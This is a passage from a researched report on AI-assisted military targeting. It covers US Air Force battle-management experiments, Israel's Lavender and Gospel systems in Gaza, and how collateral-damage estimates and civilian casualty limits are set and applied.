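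That summer, DASH 2 tested pairing itself, under the name "match effectors". Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiments, told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff needed about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported a 400-fold difference, which compares the number of courses of action produced per unit of time. The wait for an answer fell by a factor of 120.

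Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reported that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with human performance. Claude was more guarded and said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a target in cloudy weather. He attributed the problem to the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in the checks.

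Both accounts can be right, because a tool can perform as well as people and still produce many bad plans if people do too. Henley also mentions a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. Checking an hour's output at one minute per solution would take a person 100 hours. The officer would presumably look at only the first few on the list, so the software's ranking would matter a great deal.

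At the same conference, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, said he wanted to keep each use of AI narrow enough that operators still have a feeling for what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. An experienced officer notices when a plan uses an infrared-guided bomb on a target under cloud, but may not notice a poor choice of jamming aircraft in a plan that covers air, sea and space.

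At DASH 3 in September 2025, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to work out full courses of action, including fuel, routes, timing and supporting aircraft. People took about 19 minutes, and the Air Force judged 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

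This is the strongest result in the series, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The organisers had deliberately pushed participants outside their normal training, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the real networks and data. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company with the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written parts for its program beforehand. Weather entered the game only when the organisers announced it manually, so DASH 3 was a poor test of whether the developers had fixed the cloud problem.

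The comparison is also between the best tool and the typical human team. The Air Force did not give figures for the average tool or the best human team. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good start. Good software probably plans better than inexperienced staff who are under time pressure and working with unfamiliar material. It is unclear how it compares with experienced staff working with familiar material.

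In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH joined three functions into one workflow. According to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, the first tool recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked weapons and other capabilities for each option, and the third added the supporting forces. Each tool started from the previous tool's output. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team could now complete five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time a single tasking had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). A later sprint in 2026 changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* does not report what share of the plans were usable. Since DASH 3, the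 Air Force has reported more about speed and integration than about how often the plans would work.

### What is replacing AFATDS

AFATDS has outlasted several plans to modernise it. One planned successor, AXS, was to run as an app on TAK, the map software that many soldiers already use. According to Kress, in *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade*, the developers had orders to cut training from 120 hours to 40 or fewer.

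The Army's larger project is Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes it as replacing separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one body of data that many applications can use. Pairing a gun with a target becomes one of those applications, and a clash with an air corridor should show up without anyone having to message another headquarters. In June 2026 the Army put the defence company Anduril in charge of the common data layer, with Palantir, the maker of Maven, as its partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

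The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions tested the prototype. After a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026, the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized" (Military Times, 2026), and DefenseScoop (2026) noted that some parts of the prototype might not go forward. The Army wants to equip all 11 of its active divisions with NGC2 within five years, according to Breaking Defense's *Army wants to field all 11 divisions NGC2 capabilities in five-year window*. AFATDS will stay in use for much of that time. In February 2026, a soldier at Fort Carson was still typing firing data into it during Ivy Sting 4, one of the 4th Infantry Division's exercises to test its replacement.

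### What an optimiser leaves out

In the textbook problem, a planner always has a reason to use every weapon in stock, because any weapon with some chance of success lowers the expected surviving value and none raises it. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective. There is then usually no single best answer, so somebody has to choose a trade-off between damage and expense.

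The calculation also assumes that the target list is correct. The 90 percent in the example is the chance that weapon 1 destroys whatever is at A, and it would be the same if A were a school bus. A planner could allow for doubt by discounting the target's value, so that if analysts are 60 percent sure A is a launcher, its value drops from 10 to 6. But the best assignment in the example stays the same, and the strike on A goes ahead, because the discount treats hitting the wrong object as no worse than missing.

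The answer changes if the planner also enters a loss for a mistaken strike. If that loss is 20, destroying the object at A is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and the optimiser does not target it, even though the evidence about A has not changed. Nobody can measure what that loss should be, which is one reason armed forces usually estimate civilian harm separately and leave the decision to a commander. The ranked strike options in the Maven Smart System likewise depend on which considerations its builders and users have put into it.

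Some values are never expressed as numbers. A commander may want to keep a bridge that his own troops will need next week, or avoid shelling a village whose people have been giving him information. An experienced fire-support officer may remember both without anyone writing them down, but software needs an entry for each. The amber warning in Hughes's scenario appeared only because the liaison team had already entered the air corridor. If a clinic opened last month and nobody has added it to the no-strike list, the operator sees the same screen as when there is nothing to avoid.

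## Israel's targeting tools in Gaza

A program that pairs weapons with targets requires a list of targets, and in October 2023 the Israeli air force was running short. Two days into the war that followed Hamas's attack on southern Israel, Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, told the cabinet that airstrikes had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that his staff had not approved that many. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites this exchange from the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* and argues that software then made up the shortfall.

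Most of what outsiders know about that software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The first, in November 2023, described the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which proposes buildings to attack. The second, in April 2024, revealed Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to be militants, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts an officer when a marked person comes home. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 on Fire Factory, which plans munitions and schedules for targets that people have approved. In the American terms, the Gospel and Lavender are part of the find step, Where's Daddy? is part of fix and track, and Fire Factory is part of the target step.

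### The Gospel

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that merges data from separate databases and suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to look at closely because they seem more likely than others to be linked to an armed group. The data can include satellite images, intercepted communications, informants' reports and captured documents. The analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion, consult other sources where relevant, and decide whether the object is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. The army first used the system in operations during the 11-day Gaza war of May 2021.

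People who had worked in Israeli intelligence gave +972 and Local Call a harsher account. The two outlets' November investigation, excerpted in Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023), took its title from a former officer's description of the Gospel, and the reporters wrote that the system could generate targets almost automatically. The most quoted number comes from Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until January 2023, who said in an interview before the war that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 in a day. He was comparing a yearly total, mostly from quiet years, with a day in wartime, when intelligence staff would have worked faster even without the machine.

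The Israeli army said it had hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, to 10 November 2023. Ben Daniel notes that this is more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate rose from under 150 to about 430. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December.

Software was only one cause of this rise. According to the November investigation, which emanzipation (2023) published in German, wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on expected civilian deaths also contributed. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days were "power targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings. The investigation's sources said the army bombed these mainly to shock the population and put pressure on Hamas. Finding such buildings does not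 require machine learning. The Gospel made targets easier to produce, and the new policy expanded what counted as a target, but no published data separate the two effects.

### How Lavender scores people

Lavender also followed a change of policy. In earlier wars the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it was prepared to kill at home with their families present. According to the six intelligence officers whose testimony forms the basis of +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), each target required an "incrimination" process, in which an officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was senior, found out where he lived and established when he was at home. Staff could do this for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank, and staff could not do the same for tens of thousands.

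The officers said Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza, a population of 2.3 million, from 1 to 100. Engineers train the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it looks for the same features in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Many civilians do one of these things, but someone with several such features would get a high score.

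Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender's technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers usually train a classifier on examples of both kinds, here militants and civilians. In this variant, they have confirmed examples only of militants, and everyone else is an unlabelled mixture of civilians and unidentified militants. The method suits an army that has a list of militants but no list of civilians. It also makes the scores depend heavily on who is on the list of militants. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He expected this to make the software more likely to pick out civilians with similar communication patterns.

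Someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that the staff attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the machine began to list police officers and civil defence staff when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. At its peak the list had 37,000 names, a number that depended as much on the threshold officers had set that day as on the size of Hamas.

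The officers also said the software sometimes mistakenly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

### The 10 percent error rate and the 20-second check

For about two weeks the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and concluded that it had marked 90 percent of them correctly. After that, according to the officers, the army authorised staff to adopt its lists wholesale. The 10 percent error rate comes from this test, and would mean 3,700 wrongly marked people on a list of 37,000.

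Several hundred names are enough for a reasonable estimate. If the staff checked 400 people and found 360 of them correctly marked, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way. There are bigger problems with what they tested:

- They tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, while the army's policy covered members of the military wing. B. took the other 10 percent to be people outside the military wing, so it is unclear which question the checkers were answering.
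- They probably relied on much of the same intelligence as the software. If the files linked a phone to the wrong man, both could make the same mistake.
- The result applied to the threshold in force at the time. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, and the error rate among them is probably higher.

The officers said that once the lists were approved, the only remaining check on a junior suspect's identity was whether he was a man. The army assumed that neither group had women in its military wing, so a woman's voice meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

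Three dozen 20-second checks take 12 minutes. B. presumably had other work, but this suggests that an officer could have spent five minutes on each name, and that the checks were short mainly because the army wanted more targets and trusted its sample.

The check could catch only some errors. If a suspect had given his phone to his wife, the officer would hear a woman and stop, but if he had given it to his son or brother, the officer would hear a man and approve the target. B. said that phones passed on in this way accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

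Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer said that it made sense to spend an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior fighter, and that in war one had to accept the margin of error. B. has a point about grief and anger, but the army had previously relied on cross-checking the evidence about each person, not on a grieving soldier's judgment, and the new procedure dropped the cross-checking.

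### From a name to a house

The air force needed a location to strike, so the next step after scoring people was to link each of them to a place. The army's surveillance could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family home. Where's Daddy? and similar programs tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his house. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

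Officers copied the names from Lavender's lists. In the first two weeks they added several thousand, including members of Hamas's commando force, its anti-tank crews and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later, one source said, they added everyone Lavender had marked. Fairly junior officers could add names on their own authority. One recalled adding about 1,200 people because the number of attacks had fallen, and said that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision.

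In the American procedure, someone keeps a sensor on a moving target until after the strike. The officers said the Israeli army often relied only on the alert that a target had come home. If a man's phone was detected at his house at nine in the evening and the air force bombed the house at five in the morning, he could have left in the meantime, or the phone could have been there without him. The officers said the army sometimes destroyed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked again in real time.

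The army chose weapons according to the target's rank. Three of the sources said it used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive ones. It left junior suspects who lived in high-rises alone, because killing them would have taken a costlier bomb that could destroy a single floor. If a suspect lived in a building of a few storeys, the army could bomb the whole building. It also set in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept for each junior suspect, 15 or 20 by the officers' account. When a strike would have exceeded that limit, an officer called C. said, the staff moved on, with "another 36,000 waiting".

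According to Bloomberg, Fire Factory takes approved targets, calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. In effect, it solves a weapon-target assignment problem with timing added. An Israeli colonel told Bloomberg that work that once took hours now took minutes, plus a few more for human review. The officers who described the strikes on homes mentioned a rule about cheap bombs but no scheduling program, so it is unclear how many of those strikes Fire Factory planned. Of the four tools, it is the least documented in this war.

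### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects the central claims. It told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* also covers this statement. The IDF told +972 that no kill list existed and that an analyst must examine each target independently. SpaceWar quotes military spokesman Nadav Shoshani as saying that every target also needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander.

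The military set out its position in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. It says its regulations do not permit any technology to identify targets in place of a human analyst. Analysts cannot identify a person as a militant solely because he appears in Lavender, or treat a building as a target solely because the Gospel suggests it. An operational commander decides on each strike after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The military argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

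The IDF's published account mainly describes the rules, but the officers complain that people did not follow them in the first weeks of the war. The account includes neither the time analysts spent on each suggestion nor the share they rejected. These figures could help settle the matter, and a substantial rejection rate would be strong evidence that the review was real.

A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University makes it harder to accept the claim that no system tries to predict who is a militant. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that they had used the system in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He stressed that people make the decisions, as the IDF does now. +972 and Local Call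 obtained footage and slides from the lecture. +972 does not report that he named Lavender, so he could have been describing a different program, but that program would also predict who is a militant.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds that the two sides' accounts partly agree. In both, software first analyzes the data and a person then approves the target, but the accounts differ on how much that person examines. The two approvals Shoshani describes do not resolve this difference. B. said that once he had confirmed that the target was a man, there was permission to bomb, subject to a check on collateral damage. If so, the later check covered who else was in the house, not whether the army had the right man.

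### How well the testimony has held up

*‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) appeared in the *Guardian* on the same day as +972's report. +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the article was not independent confirmation. *Kill Lists*, in the *London Review of Books*, however, draws on its author's own conversations over several months.

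The *Washington Post* published the most useful corroboration in December 2024, based on its own interviews. It also described Lavender as a tool that gives each person a percentage score. Its sources said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said lightly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any such intelligence. These accounts support the charge that checks were weakened, but they also suggest that the army formally required some human evidence, as the IDF says, and that practice varied between units.

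According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. This fits the testimony, because one would expect many deaths within the same families if the army was bombing homes at night, but it does not show that software chose the homes.

Some of the best-known details come from few sources. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, and three described the rule about unguided bombs. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, although others also described a minimal check. The officers also disagree about dates. By one account, the army approved wholesale use of the lists about two weeks into the war, and a source said Where's Daddy? began tracking everyone on them only some weeks later. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. The officers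 may have served in different units or remembered events differently. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

More testimony came in September 2026, when *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's abbreviation for collateral damage, opened in Venice. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Some of this testimony had already appeared in the +972 reports, so not all 24 are new witnesses. According to Screen Daily, the film includes a claim that the army treated a 15 percent error rate as acceptable. That may refer to a different time or threshold from the 10 percent figure. The directors say they checked their claims with several people.

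The IDF's criticism of these witnesses changed over the following weeks. On 11 September it said that nobody could verify whether they had served in the army. Two weeks later, in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses had all worked in the first, with no access to the others. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reported that by 1 October the IDF was calling them junior intelligence personnel whose accounts were uncorroborated. The IDF denied that AI selects targets and that it had approved strikes risking 500 civilian deaths, according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

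The later criticism is more serious than the first and includes the concession that these people worked in targeting. An analyst who nominates targets may well not know what a lawyer or commander did with them afterwards. But this does little to answer the claims about Lavender, since identity checks happen early in the process. It also does not fit the account of the officer in the film who recalls giving clearance to bomb houses he knew had families inside.

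These disputes are hard to settle because the witnesses are anonymous, and they have good reason to be. Israel's culture minister accused the film's directors of treason, and the army's chief of staff said that the army would examine legal action against those involved, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. The lack of an agreed record also affects the legal arguments. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview by the German news site netzpolitik.org with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Any such finding depends on the officers' account of the system. If every target had the independent review that the IDF describes, much of the legal case would have to rest on the casualty limits.

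### Language models, cloud services, Lebanon and Iran

Lavender, as the officers described it, reduces a person's data to a score. Language models can also process what people say. The *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was building a ChatGPT-like model from intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. A former officer who had led the work said publicly that it needed about 100 billion words of Arabic. Noon Post, an outlet strongly critical of Israel, suggests an officer might ask such a model who had spoken angrily about the army around Hebron in the past week, and presents this as a move towards targeting people for their intentions. The original report was more limited. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists did not know whether anyone was using it.

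Even ordinary translation software can produce errors that look like evidence. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of people whom the system had wrongly listed as possible militants. Their files contained a spreadsheet with the Arabic word for "finals" in its title. The officer noticed that it was a list of about 1,000 school students sitting exams.

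According to the same report, the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than in the week before the attack of 7 October. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intelligence sources told them that officers had used the recordings to research targets in Gaza. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people there. In September, after a second review supported parts of the reporting, it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. This is one of the few cases in which a company with its own records confirmed part of the journalists' account, though it confirmed only that the recordings were stored, not how officers used them.

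There is less evidence from Lebanon. The *New York Times* reported in April 2025 that Israeli analysts had used an Arabic-language chatbot to gauge public reaction after the air force killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in Beirut in September 2024. The tool sometimes had trouble with slang and needed officers who knew the dialects to correct it. This use was intelligence analysis after a strike rather than target selection. Israel also hit well over a thousand targets in Lebanon on a single day in September 2024. This would have required a long target list, but Israel had been gathering intelligence on Hezbollah for years, so the number alone is little evidence that it used AI.

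An intelligence officer who helped choose targets for the June 2025 war with Iran told the Associated Press that AI had sifted large amounts of collected data. The work began in October 2024. Officers drew up a list of Iranian generals with details of their work and free time. Because the targets were senior and the staff had months to study them, this was closer to the old incrimination process with a faster search tool than to the lists of junior suspects in Gaza.

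## Estimating civilian harm and approving it in advance

According to the officers who worked with Lavender, the last check before a strike on a junior suspect's home was about who else was in the house. Collateral damage estimation predicts the harm a strike will do to civilians and civilian objects, and the result affects who may approve the strike. In several wars, commanders have also set a civilian casualty limit, the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which a given level of command may go ahead with a strike. Armed forces made these estimates and set these limits before they had machine learning.

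### Five questions and five levels

The best public guide to the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified version has since replaced. Staff must answer five questions before a strike:

1. Have they positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
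3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts work through these questions in up to five levels. Suppose the target is a rocket depot near a row of houses. At level 1, analysts draw an area around the depot wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the American arsenal. The houses are inside it, so the estimate is "high" and they go on to level 2. There they assume a guided weapon, which shrinks the area, but some houses are still inside. At level 3 they consider specific weapons, and at level 4 they add tighter restrictions on how the aircrew may use them. If no house is left inside the area at level 4, the estimate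 is "low" and the analysts stop. The strike may then go ahead, but only under the level 4 restrictions.

Each restriction that protects the houses also limits the aircrew, so the risk to the aircrew and the mission tends to rise with each level. The procedure lets a commander compare those risks with the risk to civilians.

If a house is still inside the area after level 4, the analysts go to level 5 and estimate casualties for the first time. They use tables that show how densely people usually occupy each kind of place by day and by night. Oak Ridge National Laboratory helps to supply these tables. A target that also serves civilians, such as a power station, always goes to level 5. If the casualty estimate exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement, the target becomes "5-High" and enters a special review for sensitive targets.

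The Joint Chiefs warn analysts and commanders not to treat the figures as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data." The method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and drivers, and secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off munitions or fuel stored at the target. In urgent cases a forward observer or the aircrew may make a quicker "field" estimate, usually by voice, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded mode.

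According to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The later steps cannot correct that error. If analysts mistake a family's house for a depot, they will count the neighbours at risk but not the family living there.

The estimate also does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs do not allow it to be the only reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target, and France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as a decision-support tool rather than a restriction.

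### A number agreed in advance

Peter Gersten, a retired American colonel who headed the operations cell for Predator drones, traces the casualty limit to a strike that never took place. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator found the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, walking out of a house in Kandahar. Gersten told Defense Daily that a military lawyer in Florida refused permission to strike, and Omar drove away. Four people had been near Omar, and nobody could prove that they were bodyguards.

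Some months later, Gersten said, US Central Command, which ran the war, held a conference to set bystander limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four bystanders, the commander could strike without arguing with the lawyers.

The limit on expected civilian deaths from a strike was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. By 2011 it had a formal name, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A commander needed approval from a higher one to exceed it, in some cases from as far up as the president. The limit also varied with the target. Gersten put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

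The limit on expected civilian casualties was also zero for most targets during much of the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Defense Daily says the limit was relaxed at the end of 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported a higher tolerance as early as April of that year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the coalition also let its own commander in the theatre, or his deputy, approve strikes that had previously needed approval from the head of Central Command.

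Asking a higher commander for approval may already have become a formality. Gersten recalled telephoning General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 14 or 15, and said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Gersten may have asked only when he had a good case, but Austin's consistent approval is little evidence that he reviewed the requests.

A limit on civilian deaths also fails when nobody predicts the deaths. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb killed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul and set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept drones from watching the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Without that knowledge,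 even a limit of zero civilian deaths would not have stopped him.

The Pentagon stopped using the limits in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not found them "either effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired general who directed the air operations centre in 2001, thought that a limit of zero was far stricter than the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

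Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian harm, saw strong evidence that lower limits led to less harm. That evidence is hard to interpret, since commanders may set low limits where the fighting is lighter. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended limits because they force commanders to discuss how much harm is acceptable before a campaign begins. In Gersten's account, the limits were supposed to end such discussions. A limit can do both if headquarters debates it beforehand and the operations room then applies it without further debate.

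### What a commander has to weigh

The legal test is proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but both accept that international law requires this kind of weighing.

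Software can help estimate the civilian harm that a commander must weigh against a strike's military advantage. It can calculate the blast area, list the known buildings inside it and estimate how many people are likely to be there. Suppose it estimates that a strike will probably kill four civilians. A commander could reasonably judge the strike lawful if the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, but the same four deaths could be excessive if the target is a junior fighter asleep at home. A casualty limit of five would allow both strikes, and a limit of three would send both to a higher commander.

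A planner who also assigned a number to the military advantage, as in the weapon-target assignment problem, would be making the legal judgment before seeing the case.

*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that no formula can settle the question. It cites the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s official commentary on the protocol, which gives commanders a fairly broad margin of judgment and expects common sense and good faith. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. This standard is looser than a casualty limit because it sets no number, but it is also stricter because a commander cannot meet it merely by keeping casualties below a set number.

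The article also argues that limits disrupt the order in which a commander's legal duties apply. A commander must first take all feasible precautions, such as waiting until a family has left or choosing a smaller weapon, and should then weigh only the harm that remains. If headquarters has already accepted 20 deaths, the staff have less reason to look for a way to reduce the number to five.

Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer cited in the article, points out that American limits were meant to tell commanders when to refer a decision to a higher authority, not to define lawful harm. That describes the rule fairly, but a busy officer who sees an estimate of 12 beside a limit of 20 can easily take the gap as permission to strike.

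### Twenty civilians for one suspect

After 7 October 2023, Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes at the higher limit. Officers who spoke to +972 described limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior suspect and more than 100 for senior Hamas officials, Common Dreams reported. If a strike kills 20 civilians and one militant, about 95 percent of the dead are civilians, even if the software identified the militant correctly.

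A December 2024 *New York Times* investigation of the same rules found that the Israeli army had suspended or relaxed those meant to protect civilians and had struck targets based on less intelligence than in earlier wars. Seven reporters interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials, according to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*.

Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarised findings that, immediately after the Hamas attack, mid-ranking officers received authority to strike a wide range of military targets even if up to 20 civilians were at risk. Firstpost (2024) added that commanders approved some strikes that endangered about 100 civilians, and that the army began to tighten its rules in November 2023.

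The *Times* findings support the officers' figure of 20 with far more interviews. The +972 sources described a limit for people on Lavender's lists, whereas the *Times* described one for many kinds of target, so the policy did not depend on that program. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) also cites Airwars data on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Those deaths were counted afterwards, so they cannot show what the officers expected when they approved each strike.

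The military acknowledged to the *Times* that its rules had changed after 7 October, and maintained that its methods were lawful. It also defended the software, saying in a statement to the *Washington Post*, which NZ Herald republished, that "these tools have minimised collateral damage".

Even if better software reduces expected civilian deaths per strike, it may not reduce them over the whole war. If it cut expected deaths per strike from ten to five, but the army carried out 300 strikes a week instead of 100, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 a week to 1,500. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so every strike could pass the test while the total grew.

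### Counting people by counting phones

To apply a limit of 20, an officer needs to estimate how many people are in the house. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how the Israeli military did this. The military had long divided Gaza into 620 blocks. An automatic system compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each block with prewar levels and treated the percentage drop as the share of residents who had left. Officers assumed every household in the block had shrunk by that share. If a house had ten residents before the war and the block seemed half empty, they assumed five people were inside. They typically did not watch the house to check.

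The pre-war figures were probably old. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found a file in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), the file listed each block's population, the number of attacks there and the surnames of its largest families. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. The organisation could not confirm what the army had used the file for. If officers relied on it, the starting count was far too low for many homes, because more than a quarter of Gaza's people had been born since the census.

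Phones can also stop connecting while their owners stay where they are. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the bombing had damaged the phone network. If 40 percent of a block's residents remain but half of their phones have no charge or signal, the system will count only 20 percent. By June 2025 the army was marking blocks "green" when it believed that no more than a fifth of the population remained, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025).

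The larger problem is that an average for a block does not show how many people are in a particular house. If 100 houses each held ten people before the war and 800 of the 1,000 residents leave, the system estimates two people in every house. But families mostly leave or stay together, so perhaps 80 houses are empty and 20 still hold ten people each, which makes the estimate wrong for every house even though the total is correct.

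The army bombs a house because it believes that a suspect is at home, and if he has stayed, his family has probably stayed too. The estimates of how many people remain are therefore likely to be too low for the houses that the army selects. In a green block, a building that held 60 people would count as holding 12, well under a limit of 20, when everyone might still be inside.

Two intelligence sources told +972 that in May 2025 they noticed the army was bombing homes it had recorded as empty or nearly empty, and that families were dying in them. One source said that the whole area his unit worked on in Khan Younis was marked green and "clearly wasn't". A strike in the city late that month hit the home of the doctor Alaa al-Najjar and killed nine of her ten children. Her husband later died of his wounds. The army said that it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated.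 Nobody has published the army's estimate of civilian harm for that house. +972 also reported that when the army bombed a school that spring, three times as many civilians died as the army had estimated were there.

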